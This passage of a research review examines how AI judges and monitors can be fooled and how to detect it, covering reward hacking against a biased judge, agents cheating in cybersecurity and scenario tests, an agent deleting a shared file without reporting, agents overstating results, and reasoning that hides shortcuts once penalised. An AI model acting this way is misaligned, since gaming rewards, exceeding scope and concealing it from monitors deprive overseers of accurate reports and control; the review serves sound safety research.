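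Wahi now adds impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. These cases can expose agents that copy stored answers, even if nobody knows how the agents reached those answers. They wouldn't catch a model that learns the wording a judge prefers, and an agent that recognised an impossible case could fail it deliberately.

### Training against a judge with a known bias

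To test a method for detecting gaming, researchers need to know when the gaming began, which they can't usually tell from ordinary training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by adding a bias to the judge themselves:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if an answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers tested four features: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B separately with each feature on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (health).

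Because they recorded the ordinary score and the bonus separately, they could see when the model began collecting the bonus instead of improving. They dated the start of gaming to the point where the reward had pulled away from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. This happened in six of the eight runs:

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Start of gaming (training step) | Odds ratio |
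|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones. In both sets of tasks, gaming began sooner when the odds ratio was higher, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers that contained it. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds, models will tend to start by exploiting the features that look most like signs of quality, and these may be the hardest for a reviewer to notice.

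The researchers used these runs to compare several detectors. Their detector is an AI agent that reads the training prompts, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what shortcut the model has learned, and searches for the point where that shortcut became common. The best version missed the reference starting point by an average of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, missed it by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on which model it used.

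Monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed the gaming completely in three of the six runs. Showing them the scores didn't help. A steady increase in self-praising answers looks suspicious, though a single one may not. This comparison included only runs with gaming, so it doesn't show how often each detector would raise a false alarm. Real judges also have many small biases, which would probably make gaming harder to detect.

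The experiment also shows how an outside judge can miss gaming. After training on instructions with a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 23.7 on IFBench, a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus. But it scored higher with the bonus on ArenaHard, where an AI judge compares answers (10.5, compared with 8.5 without it). Wang and colleagues suspect that ArenaHard's judge favored answers showing some of the habits the model had learned.

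### Reading what agents did

An AI agent leaves a record of its actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it opened. People or AI monitors can check this record for rule violations that don't show up in the score.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to read the reasoning and actions of five models during cybersecurity tests. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules prohibited. All five models cheated without being told to, at rates from 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4). When asked afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, so asking them was a poor substitute for reading the records.

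Monitors also make mistakes. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, used a similar tool on older test records and had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. This guards against false alarms but doesn't find cheating that the tool missed.

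The startup Gray Swan designs tasks that give agents an opportunity to cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

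GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. The rates were 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures are averages over 25 scenarios, so a rate of 4% could mean that a model always cheats in one scenario or occasionally cheats in many. The results only cover cheating that at least one of the scenarios makes possible.

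Agents can also raise their scores by exaggerating their results. The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents that hadn't seen a recent human method for training AI models could invent one as good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' write-ups overstated their results. A judge that read only the write-ups could easily have overrated the work, but Epoch AI could compare the claims with measured performance.

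### When a model's reasoning leaves out the gaming

Many monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, where the model may discuss a shortcut before taking it. Training can make this reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

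The model didn't appear to be gaming less, since signs of gaming in its solutions rose by 26%, according to Google's safety report (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, discussion stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in discussion.

Suppose the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would then be 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning would report slightly less gaming, even though there was more of it. (The 61% figure measures how often gaming-related terms appeared, so it can fall much further than the number of shortcuts mentioned.)

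A model's reasoning can also leave out gaming even when the model isn't penalized for mentioning it, especially if the trick is simple. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) rewarded models for tricks that need little thought, such as copying a wrong answer from a hint in the question. Models that learned these tricks through reinforcement learning often didn't mention them in their reasoning. When they instead optimized the prompt by having an AI model rewrite it, the prompts that caused frequent gaming described the trick more consistently than the reasoning had. Removing the instructions that described the trick reduced gaming and raised true quality. The AI judges that checked for gaming and for mentions of it agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels.

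A developer who improves a model by rewriting its prompt can learn a lot by reading the new prompt. Wahi describes an automatic system that was supposed to improve a judge's instructions but replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the evaluation program silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best, a mistake that only a human audit caught.

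## What agreement among several AI judges shows

In the rubric experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues counted a credit as undeserved only when all three judges on their panel rejected it. A unanimous verdict seems safer than a single judge's, because three judges are less likely to all be wrong than one is. How much safer it is depends on whether the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem and the effective number of votes

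In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if every juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the jury grows, with its accuracy approaching 100%. For yes/no questions, if each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 25 about 98%.

The theorem also implies that a bigger panel does worse than a small one on outputs that fool most judges. If each judge is right only 30% of the time, a majority of nine is right just 10% of the time.

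Errors are independent if learning that one judge is wrong about an output doesn't change the chance that another is wrong about it. At the opposite extreme, nine copies of the same judge make the same errors, so their majority is right exactly as often as one copy. Real panels fall in between. To measure how closely two judges' errors match, researchers record a 1 for each output a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then calculate the correlation φ between the two records. If two judges are each wrong 30% of the time, they are both wrong on 9% of outputs when φ is 0, on 17% when φ is 0.391, and on 30% when φ is 1.

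The *effective number of votes* is how many independent judges would carry as much information as a given panel. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, it is:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive this from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has a variance of σ², the error of their average score has a variance of:

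σ² × [1/k + φ(k − 1)/k]

If the judges' errors are independent, only the first term remains and the variance is σ²/k. If the errors are correlated, the second term approaches φσ² as the panel grows, so adding judges can't remove it. Nine judges with a φ of 0.391 have 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, and adding more such judges could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

### A panel of nine judges

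These figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

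Kohli repeated the test on SNLI and AlphaNLI, two similar datasets that also have 100 human labels per item, and on RewardBench. In RewardBench, a judge picks the better of two answers, and the benchmark supplies the correct choice. To estimate how well independent judges would perform, Kohli simulated a panel in which each judge kept its own error rates but made its errors independently of the others.

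| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on the main test, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. But a developer without labels doesn't know which judge is best, and the best judge was Qwen3-32B on the main test but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The judges were right 67.5% of the time on average on the main test, so the panel was 4.5 points better than picking a judge at random would be on average.

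Unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs in the main test, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Every judge was wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. In the simulation, differences in difficulty between pairs accounted for only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the main test.

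Kohli then tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's score on the main test only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though the weights came from the correct labels. Across the four datasets, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a simulated panel of independent judges. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the effective number of votes fell to 1.94.

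Some of these "errors" are disagreements with a divided public. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were among the third on which people disagreed most. But divided opinion can't fully explain the judges' shared errors, because the panel also had only 2.67 effective votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and fewer than two on RewardBench, where the correct choice doesn't depend on a vote. People's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli treated the annotators as interchangeable and estimated that ten human labels provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

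People can judge all of these tasks, which is necessary because calculating φ requires knowing which verdicts are wrong. For a long proof that no expert has checked, a developer therefore can't calculate the number of effective votes. It could be higher than two if the judges make different mistakes, or close to one if they all accept the same plausible but invalid step.

### Why choosing different judges helps so little

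*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Matches were more common between models that shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even after controlling for developer and architecture.

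A developer who picks the most accurate judges available may therefore be picking those with the most similar errors. Kohli saw this when reducing the panel to the best judge from each of the seven families, which lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors had a correlation (φ) of 0.60.

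The same pattern can make a majority vote less accurate than one good model at answering questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

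Similarity also affects which models a judge favours. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are after allowing for their accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

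Take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1%, so they would agree on 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.4. (The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.)

The researchers then had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84 and remained significant for every judge after the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, which was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice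 version. Self-preference is part of this wider bias, which a developer can't remove by only excluding the model under test from the panel. If all the judges resemble one model more than its rival, the whole panel may favour that model.

Choosing judges from different families does lower the correlation a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows why the benefit is small. If two judges accept a share e₁ and a share e₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is:

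e₁e₂ + φ√[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

With both error rates at 20% and φ at 0.36, the two judges agree in accepting 9.8% of false claims. Using more varied judges to lower φ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while using more accurate judges, with error rates of 10% and the same φ of 0.36, reduces it to 4.2%.

Their experiments with 15 open-weight models fit this reasoning. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

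Panels with the same average correlation can also differ in how often all their judges are wrong at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, so the effective number of votes is 3. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on 12.5% of outputs. If the number of wrong judges is always even (zero or two), they are never all wrong together, and if it is always odd (one or three), they can all be wrong on 25%.

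*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models are all wrong on the same problem. Chen also tested 67 models on a set of maths problems. All 67 were wrong together on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. Still, no voting rule that selects one of the models' answers can be right on a problem that all of them get wrong.

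### Shared errors and selected outputs

When nine judges all give an essay 8 out of 10, their scores can't show whether it is worth 8, or is worth 5 and has some quality that leads every judge to overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to an output's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The spread between judges' scores therefore reflects only the errors they don't share. Judges who agree closely can all be badly wrong, and a panel's average can be accurate even when its members disagree a lot.

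This limits how well a panel resists gaming. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the output that one judge scored highest out of 100 was about 1.8 better than average. Averaging nine independent judges would raise that to about 2.4, close to the 2.5 from a perfect judge. If the nine judges' errors have a correlation of 0.391, the figure is only about 2.1. Averaging cancels much of the error that the judges don't share, but the search can still find outputs that all nine score too high.

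To measure the shared error, a developer needs some outside evidence of quality, such as a proof checker's result. A single stronger judge is a poor substitute because, as Afrin and Shihab show, random noise in its scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. Two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the panel's would solve this problem, and they are most likely to be independent if they work in quite different ways. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) allows the outside measures to share some of the judges' error, but only by assuming that all the shared error comes from one source, which the paper calls untestable.

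### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Under stronger assumptions, a developer can work out how accurate each judge is just by counting how often the judges agree with each other. Suppose three judges pass or fail the same outputs, and:

- their errors are independent;
- each judge is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad outputs, so one number describes its accuracy;
- each judge is right more than half the time.

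Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the three accuracies. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Now let a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. The equation becomes:

2 × agreement₁₂ − 1 = a₁a₂

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of outputs, judges 1 and 3 on 70%, and judges 2 and 3 on 65%, the three equations are:

a₁a₂ = 0.48

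a₁a₃ = 0.40

a₂a₃ = 0.30

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8. Then a₂ is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and a₃ is 0.40/0.8 = 0.5. Converting back with p = (1 + a)/2 gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75%, without anyone having looked at a correct answer.

The third assumption is necessary because −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5 also solve the equations, so judges that were right only 10%, 20% and 25% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often. Two judges aren't enough, because their agreement gives only one equation for two unknown accuracies. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses this "triplet method" to combine cheap, unreliable sources of labels for training data.

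The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, is more general. It handles any number of judges and more than two labels, and it lets a judge be wrong more often about some labels than others. A program usually starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority verdicts. It estimates each judge's error rates from those labels, then uses those rates to revise the labels, giving more weight to judges that appear accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. Like the triplet method, the model assumes that judges err independently for a given true label.

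When judges share errors, this assumption makes the method overestimate their accuracy. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, any two would agree on 58% of outputs. If they share most of their errors, any two might agree on 95%. Each product in the equations is then 0.90, each a is √0.90, or about 0.95, and the estimated accuracy is 97%, although the judges are still right only 70% of the time.

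A developer can't detect this from the three judges alone, because three unknown accuracies can usually be made to fit three agreement rates. A fourth judge gives six rates for four unknowns, which exposes some violations, such as two judges that share errors with each other but not with the rest. But if all four judges share the same errors and every pair agrees 95% of the time, the equations still fit perfectly and the estimated accuracy is still 97%.

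The problem also appears with real judges. On Kohli's main test, labels from the Dawid–Skene model were right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Gorbett and colleagues used Dawid–Skene to estimate how often two AI models both accept a false claim. On film reviews, it underestimated this rate for most pairs.

Agreement among one judge's repeated answers to the same question is even weaker evidence, because they all come from the same model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers per question on difficult science and maths problems. In one set of results on the science questions, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Models from different providers also made the same confident mistakes more often than chance would explain.

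### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction uses agreement less directly. Economists developed it to get honest answers from people when nobody can check those answers. A participant earns a reward if their answer helps predict what other participants will say. For example, someone who has eaten at a restaurant should be able to write a review that helps predict other diners' reviews.

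Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted this method to score AI models. Several models answer the same question, and each takes a turn as the source and as the target. A separate model, called the expert, first estimates how likely the target's answer is without help, then estimates it again after reading the source's answer. The source's score is:

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

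If reading the source's answer raises the target's probability from 1% to 4%, the source scores log 4, or about 1.4. If it lowers the probability from 1% to 0.5%, the source scores about −0.7. The program adds these scores over all targets and experts. The expert only has to predict text, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

The first proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by lying if all the others are honest, and that no other equilibrium gives higher rewards. It assumes that the participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. A second proof drops this assumption but requires large pools of participants and experts with representative beliefs, and its guarantee is only approximate. Neither proof covers models that collude. A model also counts as honest if it reports what it believes,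 even if that belief is false.

In the main training experiment, the researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers used scores to tell honest models from deceptive ones, ordinary judges did worse than chance if the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times larger than the expert.

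The researchers' explanation is that a weak expert relies heavily on the source because it can't answer the question itself, so a misleading source visibly damages its predictions. An expert that can already answer the question relies on the source less. This could make the method valuable for outputs that no one can judge, but the other results are mixed.

For individual answers, the correlation between the peer prediction score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 with one of 3 billion and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. A developer who chose the strongest available expert would therefore have tended to reward wrong answers. The researchers suggest choosing the expert by testing several on tasks with known answers, but this requires trusted labels. The results also varied by subject. Across groups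 of questions, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Most of the deceptive models in these experiments had been instructed to deceive. When two or three of the four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored them higher than the honest ones. A much smaller expert was less prone to this error, though its results were inconsistent when three of the four were deceptive.

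The same thing can happen without any intent to deceive. If most models share a misconception, an answer that contains it will help predict the other models' answers. The researchers argue that a better-informed model can still win, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make. But the expert has to infer those mistakes from the text of the correct answer, which usually doesn't list them.

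### Questioning a judge without any labels

De Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, tests one judge at a time by asking it to demonstrate that it understands the task. The *No-Data Algorithm* borrows an idea from cryptography, where someone can prove that they know a secret by passing a series of random challenges. For each output, the test works as follows:

1. The judge produces a second example that it considers similar to the output, along with a label. It can't change either afterwards.
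2. A verifier picks one of two challenges at random. The first checks whether the parts of the original that matter to the rubric have counterparts in the new example with the same results. The second checks whether the two examples get the same results on the rubric as a whole.
3. If the judge passes, the test repeats with a new example, for r rounds in total. A single failure ends it.

According to the paper, a judge that doesn't know the correct label has at most a (1/4)ʳ chance of passing all r rounds, which is 1 in 64 for three rounds. The share of outputs on which a judge passes then indicates how far to trust it.

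The bound relies on several assumptions. The true label must follow from the rubric and a fixed rule for combining its criteria, and the verifier must be able to apply the criteria correctly. A judge that doesn't know the label must be able to prepare for only one of the two challenges. The bound of a quarter per round also requires this preparation to fail at least half the time. If it always succeeded, the judge would pass half of the rounds, or 1 in 8 tests of three rounds. Connecting passing with accuracy requires another assumption, that a judge bluffs exactly when its label is wrong.

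That last assumption failed in one of De Wynter's own experiments, which used strings of ones and zeros. A decision tree, a simple program, passed the challenges on 100% of the strings, but only 62% of its labels were correct. It could produce convincing examples without being good at labelling. Its pass rate fell to 5% on strings that followed a different rubric from the one it had learned, so the method was better at showing that a judge was using the wrong rubric than at measuring its accuracy with the right one.

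The more realistic test used 1,015 chatbot replies in West Frisian, a language with few labelled datasets. Native speakers labelled the replies so the researcher could check the results. GPT-4.1 passed the test on 86% to 88% of replies with the right rubric and on about 1% with a deliberately mismatched one. A smaller model that was poor at West Frisian passed on about 35% with the right rubric.

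In one run, GPT-4.1 passed on 86% of the replies, but only 77% of the final labels matched the native speakers', so it must have passed on at least 9% of the replies with a wrong label. Ambiguities in the rubric may explain some of these errors. Others probably got through because GPT-4.1 was also the verifier, with a different prompt, and could miss its own mistakes. The method needs no labelled data, but it needs a verifier that can apply the rubric, which a developer doesn't have for a difficult proof.

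### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement supports firmer conclusions than agreement does. If two judges give different verdicts on 30 of 100 outputs, at least one of them is wrong each time. Together they make at least 30 errors in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. A developer who requires both judges to be at least 90% accurate therefore knows that at least one falls short. The developer can conclude this without knowing any correct answer or assuming anything about how the judges' errors are related.

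*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an automatic check. The program goes through every possible count of correct labels and checks whether both judges could meet the required accuracy. If no count allows this, it raises an alarm. An earlier version, in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), checked three models grading another model's arithmetic. The alarm can't identify which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off when the judges agree on a mistake.

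The logic is sound, but the 2025 paper's worked example appears to be wrong. It compares verdicts from GPT-4 and MT-Bench's human authors on 25 pairs of answers, and requires each to be right more than half the time on every kind of verdict (first answer better, second answer better, or tie). Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key would let both meet this requirement. But if the human authors' verdicts were all correct, GPT-4 would be right on 3 of 4 pairs where the first answer was better, 10 of 18 where the second was better, and 3 of 3 ties. Both would then meet the requirement, so the alarm should not have gone off.

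Some shared errors are also provable when the judges contradict themselves in the same way. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and ask two models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same error. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those, they both accept the true claim as well, so these shared errors are certain without any labels. In the other 4, at least one model accepts only the false claim, and the verdicts don't distinguish these pairs from ones the models got right.

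On three datasets, the researchers used labels to measure how much this check misses. Among the pairs where two models accepted the same claim, the claim was typically false in 8% to 37%, depending on the dataset, but the check could prove only 2% to 11%.

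## Checking answers for contradictions

A model can contradict itself in many ways besides accepting both a claim and its opposite. Suppose it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Nobody knows the right probabilities, but a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

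Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this reasoning into a general method. A *consistency check* combines a relation P between questions with a relation Q that must then hold between the correct answers:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The x's are questions and the y's are their correct answers. The tester finds questions that satisfy P and checks whether the model's answers satisfy Q. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong, though the tester can't tell which from this check alone. In the World Cup example, P is that winning requires getting through the group stage, and Q is that getting through is at least as likely as winning. A person must be able to verify both relations but doesn't need to know any of the answers.

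Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using 36 relations that should hold between a model's outputs for related inputs.

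### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Fluri and colleagues first tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). People can see that it wins games, but they can't tell whether 0.3 is the right rating for a particular position. The researchers used four checks:

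- **Board transformations.** If there are no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the rating.
- **Position mirroring.** Exchanging White's and Black's situations gives an equivalent position.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it.
- **Recommended moves.** The rating should stay about the same after the move that Leela considers best.

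The table gives the share of positions where two ratings that should match differed by more than 0.05, and the share where they differed by more than 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a win.

| Check | Positions | Differed by more than 0.05 | Differed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
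| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Some small differences in the estimated chance of winning after a recommended move are legitimate, because the outcome becomes more certain as a game goes on. The large differences are serious errors. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, which let White force checkmate, it put Black's chance at 0%.

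Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before giving a rating cut failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers also replaced random sampling of pawnless positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modified positions to make the contradictions larger. With Leela at a higher search setting, the algorithm found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, nine times the rate in a random sample, and a second run found them in 0.2%. Differences above 0.05 were less common than in the random sample (about 9%, compared with 15%). A random sample can therefore understate how large the worst contradictions are.

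### Forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the leading OpenAI models of 2023, with four checks. The negation check requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to 1. The paraphrase check requires the same forecast however the question is worded. The monotonicity check uses quantities that can only move one way over time, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, and requires the forecasts to move the same way. The Bayes' rule check requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A).

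The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it was above 0.2.

| Check | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simpler checks but barely better on Bayes' rule. Random variation, measured by asking exactly the same question four times, accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

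In an experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, then decided again after researchers had made the suspects' criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. People who disagree about who should get bail can still agree that an extra crime shouldn't help a suspect get it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reversed the order in which two sides presented their arguments, and found that eight of the models acting as judges had a significant preference for one position in the order.

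### Measuring a contradiction by the money it would lose

Simple violation measures can give a serious contradiction the same score as a mild one. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite add up to 10 points more than 100%, and forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 10 points less. But 1% is a much stronger claim than 60%, and someone who bets at 1% odds can lose much more. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures inconsistency by arbitrage, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

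In their imaginary market, the model's forecasts are the starting prices. A trader who moves a price from f to p earns log(p/f) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't, and a negative result is a loss. Suppose the forecasts are 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite. The trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p, which are consistent. The total profit is:

if the event happens: log(p/0.5) + log(p/0.4)

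if it doesn't: log((1 − p)/0.5) + log((1 − p)/0.6)

The trader's guaranteed profit is highest when the two amounts are equal, at p ≈ 0.449, where it is about 0.010. Forecasts of 89% and 1% would guarantee about 0.057, nearly six times as much. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. They use guaranteed profit as the unit for all ten of their checks, so they can combine the results.

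They then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes were already known, using forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

| Arbitrage measure | Correlation with Brier score, prediction-market questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
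|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

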